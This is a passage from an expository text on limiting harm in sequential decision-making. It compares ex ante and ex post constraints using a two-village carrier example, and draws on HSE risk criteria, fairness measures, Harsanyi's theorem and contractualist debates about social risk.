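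The framework divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, except for special reasons. In the middle region, people may run a risk for its benefits, provided that those responsible keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom region are so small that HSE would not usually ask for further precautions, though the duty to take reasonably practicable ones remains. The framework is much like a limit combined with a penalty, which the carrier's designer might use to prevent both severe and pointless harm.

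For deaths, HSE gives these boundaries:

| What HSE considers | Boundary |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Risk of death to a member of the public, imposed in the wider interest of society, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Anyone's risk of death, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people, upper limit | 1 in 5,000 a year |

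The limits on individual risk have the form $\mathbb{E}[H_i]\le\tau_i$. If a run lasts one year, each person is a party, and $H_i$ equals 1 if person $i$ dies and 0 otherwise, then $\mathbb{E}[H_i]$ is that person's probability of dying during the year. The tolerance $\tau_i$ is ten times as high for workers as for the public. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, applies the test to hypothetical people at greatest risk rather than to an average resident, which avoids the problem of the house on the bend.

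The last row of the table is a chance constraint on the number of people who die in a single accident, whoever they are. HSE applies this constraint to major industrial sites. It based the figure on the risk from installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the constraint may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

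Neither type of limit implies the other. Two hypothetical plants each have 1,000 people living nearby. The first has a 1 in 2,500 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 50 residents, the wind would determine which 50, and each resident is equally likely to be among them. The second plant has small leaks that kill one person at a time.

| | Risk to each resident | Expected deaths a year | Probability of an accident with 50 or more deaths | Exceeds |
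|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with explosions | 1 in 50,000 a year | 0.02 | 1 in 2,500 a year | Accident criterion only |
| Plant with leaks | 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.2 | 0 | Individual limit only |

The plant with leaks kills ten times as many people on average but meets the accident criterion, because its deaths never occur together. The plant with explosions meets the individual limit, at one fifth of the allowed level.

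A risk can also pass both tests and still kill people regularly. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the risk is annual, it is at HSE's broadly acceptable level for each person, yet the expected number of deaths is five a year. If the deaths occur separately, the accident criterion does not apply. Those deaths would count under both a cap on expected total harm and the duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

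HSE says its figures are guidelines to use with common sense, not rigid benchmarks, and that the individual limits "rarely bite". In linear programming terms, these limits are usually slack. In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 for workers in farming, forestry and related industries, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE's decisions often depend much more on concern about the wider effects of an accident.

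Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, say that industry widely uses the 2001 document to set the boundaries between the regions. In June 2025, HSE announced that it was moving the framework to new web pages with "no intent to change the principles". HSE's current account of its work still lists incidents that could harm many people separately from other risks to workers and the public.

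## Limiting how harm is spread in what actually happens

Separate limits for each village do not distinguish between three of the carrier's policies: tossing one coin for both days, tossing a separate coin each day, and sending one load down each road. All three earn 19 and do two units of total harm in every run, so a tail limit on total harm cannot distinguish between them either. An ex post limit can, because it depends on how harm is divided among the parties within each run.

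### Measuring the spread within a run

An ex post measure reduces the harm vector of each run to one number and then summarises that number over runs. Here are four examples, where $H_{(1)}\ge H_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge H_{(n)}$ are the harms of a run sorted from largest to smallest:

- The expected largest harm is $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\max_i H_i]$.
- The probability that any party suffers more than a cap $\kappa$ is $\Pr^{\pi}(\max_i H_i>\kappa)$.
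- The expected average harm of the $m$ worst-off parties is $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[\tfrac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}H_{(j)}\bigr]$.
- The expected gap, a simple inequality index, is the expectation of $|H_i-H_j|$ averaged over all pairs of parties.

| Policy | Expected largest harm | Probability that a village suffers more than 1 unit | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for both days | 2 | 1 | 2 |
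| Separate tosses | 1.5 | ½ | 1 |
| One load down each road | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average harm to the worst-off parties is the CVaR formula with people in place of runs. It matters in larger populations, where it can rise even when the largest harm does not. If one of ten households suffers 10 units of harm and the rest suffer none, the largest harm is 10 and the two worst-off households average 5. If a second household also suffers 10 units, the largest harm stays at 10 but the average rises to 10.

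A limit on the gap has the same fault as the penalty for disproportionate harm, because the carrier can satisfy it by harming village 2 as well. It therefore needs another limit beside it. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure without this fault, the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts people's rewards and gives the most weight to the lowest. For harm, the equivalent is

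$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_jH_{(j)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0.$$

This sum rises when anyone suffers more harm, and it falls when harm moves from a worse-off party to a better-off one without reversing their order. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the carrier's three policies have expected values of 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Harming only village 1 by one unit scores 0.75, so adding harm to village 2 no longer counts as an improvement.

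### Which limit implies the other

The largest harm in a run is never less than any one party's harm, so

$$\max_i\mathbb{E}[H_i]\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i H_i\bigr].$$

A cap on the expected largest harm therefore also caps every party's expected harm at the same level. The converse is false, as the single toss shows. A designer who sets only separate limits can keep the expected largest harm to at most $d$ by giving each of the $n$ parties a tolerance of $d/n$, because the largest harm never exceeds the sum of all the harms. With a thousand parties, each tolerance is then a thousandth of $d$.

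The same inequality holds for any convex measure, meaning one whose value for the average of two harm vectors is never more than the average of its values for each. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex measure for the expected harms is at most the measure's expected value over runs. The average over the worst-off parties, the gap and the generalised Gini measure are all convex.

A yes-or-no test is not convex, so neither order is always stricter. Suppose the carrier takes road 1 twice with probability 0.6 and the detour twice otherwise. Village 1's expected harm is 1.2 units, which breaks a cap of 1, but nobody is harmed in 40% of runs.

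Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, give a more striking example. Tina fishes for tuna and Sam for salmon, and they must divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored. For each kind of fish, it has an independent 1% chance of yielding 1,000 tons and otherwise yields none. If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, so neither has reason to envy the other in advance. But Sam will probably catch nothing, and the chance that neither ends up envious is only 0.99%. If Tina gets one known ground and Sam gets the other two grounds, Tina has reason to envy Sam in advance, but the chance that neither ends up envious is 99%.

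The extreme odds matter here. Igarashi and Oh prove that any division that is envy-free in advance also has the best chance of being envy-free afterwards if the catches follow independent Poisson distributions, a common model for counts, and each ground has the same expected yield of both fish.

How much reward an agent loses under an ex post limit depends on whether it can share harm between villages within a run. With two loads, the carrier can earn as much under a cap on the expected largest harm as under the same cap on each village's expected harm, for any cap between 0 and 2. With a single load, no policy can share the harm within a run. If each village's expected harm is capped at half a unit, the carrier can choose between the two roads by coin toss and earn 9.5. Under the same cap on the expected largest harm, it must take the detour half the time and earns at most 7.

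### Keeping a record for each party

To enforce an ex post limit, the agent needs to know who has already suffered. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the fairness of a series of decisions often depends on its history. The running total that was enough for tail limits does not separate the parties, so the state must instead include a vector $k=(k_1,\dots,k_n)$ of the harm each party has suffered so far.

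Let $\varphi$ be the function that turns a run's harm vector into a number, with $\varphi(0)=0$, and let $c(s,a,s')$ now be the vector of harms in one step. As with tail limits, the program charges the agent at each step for the change in $\varphi$, and the charges over a run add up to $\varphi(H)$. The limit $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(H)]\le d$ is then linear in the occupancies of the enlarged process:

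$$\sum_{s,k,a}x(s,k,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[\varphi\bigl(k+c(s,a,s')\bigr)-\varphi(k)\Bigr]\le d.$$

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for rewards. The construction works whether or not $\varphi$ is convex, so it also covers the probability that some party exceeds a cap.

Suppose $\varphi$ is the largest harm and the carrier took road 1 on the first morning, so the record is $(1,0)$. Taking road 1 again would raise the largest harm from 1 to 2 and incur a charge of one unit, while taking road 2 would leave it at 1 and incur no charge. With a cap of 1, the carrier therefore sends one load down each road and earns 19.

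The difficulty is the number of possible records. With ten parties and harm levels from 0 to 4, there are $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ of them, and in the worst case the program needs a copy of every original state for each one. If the parties are interchangeable, so that swapping any two changes nothing about future rewards, transitions or harms, the program needs to record only how many parties are at each level. That leaves

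$$\binom{14}{4}=1{,}001$$

records. The two villages are not interchangeable, because road 1 earns more than road 2.

Limiting the probability that any party's harm exceeds a cap takes fewer records. If the cap is one unit, the program tracks whether each party has suffered 0 or 1 units, and uses a single extra record for all histories in which some party's harm has exceeded the cap. With ten parties, this takes 1,025 records, or 12 if the parties are interchangeable.

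Sometimes an organisation would need the records anyway. *It's a matter of timescale* describes a company that assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to different toxic doses. A scheduler that tracks each worker's dose during the month can move whoever has had the most to a safer task. But in a process that runs for years, a complete record can grow without bound. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes discounting older entries, which keeps the record bounded but makes past harm count for less.

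Even with only two parties, limiting how harm is spread can be computationally hard when the amounts of harm are large. Suppose the detour closes and each day's load does a different whole number of units of harm to whichever village it passes. In every run, the larger of the two villages' totals is at least half of all the harm, so the expected value of the larger total can equal half only if every run divides the harm equally. Deciding whether this is possible is the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. This problem is NP-complete, though it is easy when the numbers are small.

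### When the parties share a fate

A policy that harms everybody or nobody treats the parties equally in every run, but concentrates harm in the bad runs. For example, the carrier can toss a coin, then send one load down each road on heads and both loads by the detour on tails. Alternatively, it can always send one load by the detour and toss a coin to choose a road for the other, so that exactly one village suffers.

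| | Both villages or neither | Exactly one village |
|---|---|---|
| Harm vectors, equally likely | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| Expected reward | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Expected harm to each village | ½ | ½ |
| Expected largest harm | ½ | 1 |
| Expected gap | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of 2 units in total | ½ | 0 |

Each village faces the same risk under both policies. Capping the expected largest harm at half a unit permits only the policy that harms both villages or neither, while banning two units of total harm permits only the policy that harms one village. If the designer imposes both limits, the carrier must do no harm in half of all runs and one unit of harm in the rest, and its best expected reward falls to 11.

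*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes the same choice on a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers live and two die. He can also let all four into the lifeboat, which then has an even chance of sinking and killing everyone. Either way, each passenger has a 50% chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is two. A skipper who wants to avoid catastrophes will draw lots, one who values a common fate will put everyone in the lifeboat, and one who cares about neither will be indifferent.

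When the harm is death, the number of deaths in a run determines every ex post measure that treats people alike. The largest harm is 1 if anybody dies, so its expectation is the probability of at least one death, and a cap on that expectation does not distinguish one death from a thousand. The gap is greatest when half the population dies and zero when everyone does. Using either measure therefore requires a separate limit on the number of deaths.

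Gajdos and colleagues argue that it can also matter how many others a person dies with. In their example, a factory has four shifts, each with a one-in-eight chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and at most one accident can happen. Five workers each cover one or two shifts. Two possible rosters are compared. Each worker's risk of death is the same under both, and so is the probability of any given number of deaths. But under the first roster, one worker has a one-in-four chance of dying alone, while under the second, two workers each have a one-in-eight chance of dying alone.

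They suggest recording, for each person $i$ and number $k$, the probability that $i$ dies in an accident that kills exactly $k$ people. This takes $n^2$ numbers for $n$ people, far fewer than the $2^n$ possible sets of victims when $n$ is large. Each of these probabilities is an expectation over runs, so the enlarged linear program can limit it.

### Keeney's conflict between equity and catastrophe

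In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that making people's risks more equal can make large accidents more likely. Consider two people whose deaths are independent events with probabilities $p_1>p_2$. A policy moves an amount $\delta$ of risk from the first person to the second, with $0<\delta\le(p_1-p_2)/2$, so that the second person's risk does not overtake the first's. The expected number of deaths stays the same. But if the deaths are still independent afterwards, the probability that both people die becomes

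$$(p_1-\delta)(p_2+\delta)=p_1p_2+\delta\,(p_1-p_2-\delta),$$

which is higher than before. The probability that nobody dies rises by the same amount, and the probability of exactly one death falls by twice that amount.

Suppose a regulator ranks policies by the expected value of some function $u$ of the number of deaths. The regulator favours the more equal risks only if

$$u(0)+u(2)>2u(1),$$

in other words, only if it prefers an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. An aversion to catastrophe is the opposite preference. Keeney concluded that the two attitudes conflict. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a policy replaces one certain death with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk to each of 1,000 people. There is then a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do.

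Keeney's result depends on the individual risks being independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that when two people's individual risks are fixed, the distribution of deaths becomes more catastrophic exactly when the correlation between the risks increases. Making risks more equal may also change their correlation, which can outweigh the effect Keeney found. Their example starts with independent risks of 0.5 and 0.25 and compares several ways of equalizing them. The table also includes the case where the equalized risks are independent.

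| Risks | Correlation | Probability that both die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25, independent | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.375 each, independent | 0 | 0.141 |
| 0.375 each, slightly opposed | −0.07 | 0.125 |
| 0.375 each, never both | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.375 each, both or neither | 1 | 0.375 |

Independence is a poor assumption for harms that all come from one agent's policy, because the policy helps determine which harms occur together, though it may be a fair assumption for unrelated accidents. When the carrier tosses a coin to decide which one of the two villages to harm, the villages face equal risks and total harm never reaches two units, so a policy can equalize risks and still avoid large totals. However, harm is unequal within each run, because one village bears all of it.

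The conflict also depends on ranking policies by the number of deaths alone. A function of that number gives the same value to killing a known person and killing someone chosen by lot, so it can rank equal risks higher only by ranking a more variable death toll higher. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, a 1985 paper by Keeney and Robert Winkler, removes this restriction by combining the number of deaths, the equality of risks beforehand and the equality of outcomes afterwards in a single utility model. In a constrained process, the designer can limit each of the three separately.

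Evidence about what people prefer is mixed. In 1982, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reported that most people's answers showed an aversion to catastrophe when the choice was between one certain but unidentified death among $N$ people and an independent $1/N$ risk of death for each. Rheinberger and Treich later reviewed studies of several kinds of social risk in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it.

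### Learning to balance each run

Most work on learning under ex post measures concerns the distribution of rewards and maximises expected welfare instead of limiting harm. In an early example, *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues' main measure of welfare was the geometric mean of users' rewards, which is zero if any user gets nothing.

No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected welfare unless P = NP, even when nothing is random. The proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people. Each item becomes a state, and each action gives the item to one person, so finding the best policy is the same as finding the best division. An agent that maximises the welfare of expected rewards avoids this difficulty, because it can in effect split an item by drawing lots.

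Fan and colleagues also showed how much welfare an agent can lose without a record of past rewards. In their example, one of $n$ users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives a reward of 1 to every user except one. If it remembers who has already received a reward, it leaves that user out, and everyone ends up with 1. If its choice depends only on the current state, it leaves out the right user with probability $1/n$. Otherwise somebody gets nothing, so expected welfare is $1/n$.

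Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running record $r_{\text{acc}}$ of each user's discounted reward. It also learns a vector $Q(s,a)$ that estimates each user's future reward. After $t$ steps it usually chooses the action that maximises

$$W\bigl(r_{\text{acc}}+\gamma^{t}Q(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $W$ is the welfare function, and occasionally it explores at random. When it updates $Q$, however, it assumes that future choices will ignore the record, so its estimates can undervalue what an agent with memory could achieve.

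The published proof that these estimates converge has a gap. It assumes that similar estimates lead to similar updates, but this can fail when two actions are nearly tied. For example, future rewards of $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ both have a geometric mean of 2, so a tiny change in either estimate can switch the update from one vector to the other.

Welfare Q-Learning still did well in simulations. In one, a taxi served several routes, each counted as a user. The algorithm had the highest average geometric mean of all the methods and the second-highest total reward. Using the same learned estimates without the record lowered both figures. Maximising a weighted sum of rewards gave the highest total but the lowest geometric mean, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Learning slowed as the number of routes grew.

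In June 2026 Kim and colleagues published a method that learns from recorded data, without further trial and error, to maximise expected welfare, the welfare of expected rewards, or a combination of the two. They tested it with a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The taxi served both groups in every run when it maximised expected welfare, but when it maximised the welfare of expected rewards, it served only one group in each run and balanced the groups only on average. After three trips for one group, the policy that maximised expected welfare switched to the other group, while the other policy carried on as before.

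Balancing rewards within each run can lower their averages. In a navigation task with three objectives, the policy that maximised expected welfare earned lower average rewards than the one that maximised the welfare of expected rewards, but its results varied much less between runs. The method also needs recorded data that cover the relevant reward histories as well as states and actions. If the data never show what happens after one group has fallen behind, the agent can't learn how to help that group catch up.

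Siddique and colleagues argue that an agent should maximise the welfare of expected rewards rather than expected welfare, which they say cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is non-linear. For concave welfare functions such as theirs, Jensen's inequality supports the opposite conclusion. Expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of expected rewards, so guaranteeing a level of expected welfare also guarantees at least that level of welfare of expected rewards, but not vice versa. They would be right if fairness meant only equal prospects, since maximising expected welfare can sacrifice some equality of prospects.

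The method adjusts a trained policy without retraining it. A separate network estimates how each action would affect welfare, and the agent uses these estimates to scale the policy's original action probabilities. The network's inputs include the rewards received so far. This record is essential for optimizing expected welfare, but an agent that has access to the time step can achieve any attainable expected rewards without it.

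### How the order changes what an agent can guarantee

The choice of order also matters when an agent lacks information. Barak and Talgam-Cohen study a planner who must place a facility by relying on people to report where they live. People may lie if doing so would bring the facility closer on average, so the planner needs a rule that gives them no reason to. On a line, the planner can toss a coin between the leftmost and rightmost reported positions. If these are a distance $L$ apart, everyone's expected distance from the facility is $L/2$, because each person's distances to the two ends add up to $L$. No rule can make the largest expected distance smaller, because the distances from the facility to the two people at the ends always add up to at least $L$.

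The expected largest distance is harder to control. Under any truthful rule, it can be 1.5 times what it would be at the best location, the midpoint. The planner cannot choose the midpoint because someone at one end could exaggerate their position to pull the facility closer. In a plane, Barak and Talgam-Cohen's truthful rule keeps the largest expected distance within 1.598 times the optimum, while no truthful rule can guarantee an expected largest distance below 1.605 times the optimum. As the number of dimensions grows, the best possible guarantee for both measures approaches twice the optimum.

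An ex post objective is sometimes the easier one. In the budget problem of Dütting and colleagues, where an agent learns recipients' values one at a time, the agent is guaranteed half the welfare of expected values that perfect foresight would allow. If welfare is the geometric mean and the agent applies it within each run, an equal split does as well as perfect foresight. The geometric mean of the products of shares and values equals the geometric mean of the shares times the geometric mean of the values, so the best shares do not depend on the values.

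Missing information can also keep an agent from doing well on an ex ante objective. If the welfare function gives more weight to the worst off than the geometric mean does, and the agent has only samples of past values, no finite number of samples allows a guarantee better than $1/n$. The agent has to give most of the budget to whichever recipient has the poorest prospects, and it may not be able to tell from the samples who that is.

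In *Randomized Online Fair Division*, Chen and Long (2026) consider an agent that must give away indivisible goods as they arrive, without knowing what will come next. If it picks one of $n$ people at random and gives that person everything, everyone has an equal chance, but the outcome is as unequal as possible. However, no algorithm can guarantee each person any fixed positive fraction of a fair share in every outcome, even if each person may also count one good that went to someone else.

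Chen and Long therefore study two intermediate requirements, a minimum level of fairness with high probability and a minimum expected level. They score each outcome's fairness by the fraction of a fair share that the worst-off person receives, again counting one additional good and capping the score at 1. If the agent gives each good to a person chosen independently at random, the guaranteed expected score falls towards zero as $n$ grows, roughly as $1/\ln n$. Their algorithm coordinates the random choices, using quotas so that each person regularly receives some of the goods they value. This keeps the guaranteed expected score at about 0.38 or more for large $n$, and everyone still has equal chances in advance.

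## Should the limit apply before or after chance has acted?

Suppose an agent has a job that will cause harm, and it can divide the harm between two people in two ways. It can toss a coin and put 2 units on the loser, or put 1.2 units on each person for certain.

| | Expected harm to each person | Expected largest harm |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 units each | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A limit of 1.5 on the expected largest harm forbids the toss, even though both people expect less harm from it and would ask for it beforehand. This is the main objection to ex post limits. Defenders of such limits reply that somebody will certainly bear the 2 units. The two people agree on the toss only because neither knows who will lose, and once the coin has landed, the loser would rather have had the 1.2 units.

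The objection assumes that people judge their prospects by expected harm. If the badness of a harm to a person grows with the square of its size, the toss has an average badness of 2 for each of them and the certain harm has a badness of 1.44. Both then prefer the equal split, and the limit no longer conflicts with anyone's preference. But the conflict returns if the equal split does 1.45 units of harm to each person. Its badness for each is then 2.10, so both prefer the toss, even though the equal split still complies with the limit.

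### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that counts against ex post limits, and against other limits on distribution too. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises about prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

- The ranking of prospects from better to worse overall obeys expected utility theory.
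- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by their average utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, base the theory on four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if prospect A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which is better. Continuity requires that if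 A is better than B and B is better than C, then A mixed with a small enough chance of C is still better than B, and C mixed with a small enough chance of A is still worse than B.

The conclusion is that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher expected sum of people's utilities, on suitably chosen scales. The two villages show where the sum comes from. Let $V(h_1,h_2)$ be the overall utility of an outcome in which the villages suffer $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $V(0,0)=0$. One of the carrier's policies harms both villages or neither, with equal probability, and another harms exactly one, chosen by coin toss. Each village has an even chance of one unit of harm under either policy, and the expected reward is the same, so by ex ante Pareto the policies are equally good. By expected utility theory, each is worth the average of its two outcomes:

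$$\tfrac12V(1,1)+\tfrac12V(0,0)=\tfrac12V(1,0)+\tfrac12V(0,1).$$

It follows that $V(1,1)=V(1,0)+V(0,1)$. Harming both villages is exactly as bad as harming the first alone plus harming the second alone, and the same argument works for other amounts of harm. When village 2 suffers nothing, ex ante Pareto also makes the overall ranking agree with village 1's own ranking, so $V(h_1,0)$ is a positive multiple of village 1's utility $u_1(h_1)$. The general result is

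$$V(h_1,h_2)=w_1u_1(h_1)+w_2u_2(h_2).$$

The carrier's owner is a person too, so the reward enters the same sum. If utilities are proportional to reward and harm, the best policy maximises expected reward minus a fixed multiple of each village's expected harm. The theorem rules out a separate limit on how harm is distributed.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that utility in this sense need not be the same as well-being. If each further unit of harm lowers a village's utility by more than the last, total utility can be higher when harm is spread out. If utility is minus the square of harm, the villages together lose 4 units of utility with one coin toss for both days, 3 on average with separate tosses, and 2 with one load down each road. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. Greaves thinks the dispute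 with Sen is largely about the word "well-being", which had no exact scale until decision theory supplied one.

Neither side's view on that question supports an ex post limit. The sum can be higher for an even split because each village would dislike a gamble with its own harm, but it is the same for "both or neither" as for "exactly one", whatever the shape of the utilities.

### Which premise to reject

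Anyone who cares about the distribution itself has to give up a premise. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, gave up the first. Suppose one load has to pass one of the villages, and harming village 1 is just as bad as harming village 2. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing village 1. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives each village a fair chance. He accepted expected utility as a theory of what is good for one person, but rejected independence as a requirement on the overall ranking. A limit of half a unit on each village's expected harm gives the result he wanted, since it permits the toss and forbids the carrier to choose a village without one.

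This position has the awkward consequence that an agent can prefer a policy whose result it will judge worse however the coin lands. Suppose the agent judges the options at the start of this section by the largest expected harm to anyone. The toss is then better, because that harm is 1 with the toss and 1.2 without it. But if the coin lands heads, the harms are $(2,0)$, which is worse than $(1.2,1.2)$ by the same standard, and tails is just as bad. A defender of Diamond can answer that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being the agent's chosen victim. The modeller would then have to record how the agent picked the victim as well as how much harm it did.

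Fleurbaey, another economist, keeps expected utility for the overall ranking and gives up ex ante Pareto. His criterion replaces each distribution of well-being with the equal distribution that would be just as good, then averages over chance. Applied to harm, the criterion becomes the expected largest harm if only the worst-off person matters. $(2,0)$ is then as bad as 2 units each, so the toss scores 2 and the certain harm scores 1.2. With a milder aversion to inequality, such as the square root of the average squared harm, the toss scores 1.41, still worse than the certain harm.

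In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey's criterion behaves like an ex ante one when risk creates no inequality, as when both villages always share the same fate, and like an ex post one when the final pattern of well-being is certain and the only unknown is who gets what. In the coin toss, for example, the agent knows that one person will have 2 units and the other none. If it also knew who would have which, the two people would no longer agree. Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve make this argument in a 2013 chapter, "Decide as You Would with Full Information!"

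Greaves mentions a related argument against ex ante Pareto, that people are the authority on their own tastes but not on matters of fact. This is a good reason to overrule people who agree on a risky policy because they have misjudged the odds, but not two people who correctly believe that a coin is fair.

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) say that anyone more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between "irrationality and paternalism". Critics accuse Diamond of irrationality and Fleurbaey of paternalism. Paternalism seems the easier charge to answer in a case like the coin toss, where Fleurbaey's approach overrides an agreement that is bound to break down as soon as people learn the result. It is much harder to answer when the certain alternative is nearly as bad for everybody as losing the toss.

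### The axioms a hard limit breaks

The theorem also applies to limits on expected harm, because an agent that obeys such a limit violates expected utility theory even if nobody cares about distribution. For example, a carrier that may do at most one expected unit of harm ranks two detours, which earn 8, above two trips on road 1, which earn 20 but break the limit. If each plan is replaced with an even chance of that plan or two detours, the first still earns 8, while the second earns 14 on average and does one expected unit of harm. The second plan now complies with the limit, so the carrier prefers it. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

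Continuity fails when a plan does exactly as much harm as the limit allows. Sending one load down road 1 and the other by the detour earns 14 and does exactly one unit of harm, so the carrier prefers it to two detours, and prefers two detours to two trips on road 1. But if the first plan is mixed with any chance of taking road 1 twice, expected harm exceeds one unit and the carrier ranks the mixture below two detours. If the carrier doesn't rank the plans that break its limit, completeness fails too.

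An absolute prohibition can violate fewer axioms. An agent that first minimises expected harm, then maximises reward among the policies that tie, violates only continuity, because no gain in reward can compensate for any increase in expected harm.

Whether these violations are faults depends on what the limit is for. Greaves separates three parts of textbook utilitarianism: a theory of well-being, the rule that overall good is the sum of well-being, and the claim that one ought to maximise the good. Harsanyi's theorem supports only the summing rule. A designer can accept the sum as a measure of how good a policy is and still hold that the agent may not harm a person beyond some level, even to bring about the best result. The limit is then part of a theory of what is permissible and needs a separate defence.

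### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is such a theory. An act is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject allow it. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so a thousand small complaints can't together outweigh one large one. The theory is straightforward to apply when an act's results are certain. When they are uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether a person's complaint depends on their prospects before chance has acted or on what actually happens to them.

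Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante answer. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 cures 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know.

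In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) assigns a value of 10 to full health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. If harm is the shortfall from full health, the vaccines compare as follows.

| | Largest expected harm to any child | Expected largest harm | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 2 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Vaccine 2 | 0.01 | 10, almost exactly | 10,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |

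A cap of 1 on each child's expected harm permits only vaccine 2, and a cap of 5 on the expected largest harm permits only vaccine 1. A cap of 100,000 on the expected total permits vaccines 2 and 3.

Frick argues for vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. A doctor with only Ann to treat would give her vaccine 2, which has an expected value of 9.99, against 8 for vaccine 1. The same is true of every other child, so the doctor can tell each of them, including those who later die, that the choice was in their interest. The doctor cannot say this to the 1,000 under vaccine 3. Ex post contractualism rules out vaccines 2 and 3 for the same reason, that somebody will die, so it does not account for this difference. Scanlon once held the ex post view but changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

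Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the others of extra-heavy glass. You must let him fire either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will slightly disfigure each hostage and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds say you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the rest. So on the ex ante view, you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

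The arithmetic behind this is general. When all $n$ parties have the same prospects,

$$\mathbb{E}[H_i]=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_jH_j\Bigr],$$

so minimising each party's expected harm is the same as minimising the total. Here the death costs 10 units and the 25 disfigurements cost 12.5. With 19 hostages behind heavy glass, the disfigurements would cost 9.5 and the ex ante view would spare the person in the ordinary box. For Rüger this is the adding up of small harms that contractualism set out to avoid, since no single hostage's injury gets worse as their number grows. Frick calls it counting the numbers without aggregating, because each hostage, thinking only of themselves, would choose the same way.

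I find a different lesson more useful for a designer.

Painting the boxes changes what an ex ante limit permits, even though it affects only what the agent knows and not anyone's injuries. An agent could therefore comply by choosing not to find out who its victims are. Frick accepts a version of this: he would let doctors give a vaccine that is useless to some children if the test to identify them were very expensive, because doctors can justify limits on what they spend on information. Rüger considers a case where doctors have already run the test but lost the results, and thinks the loss cannot make the vaccine acceptable. A designer who limits each party's expected harm has to specify whose information sets the probabilities and what the agent must do to improve that information.

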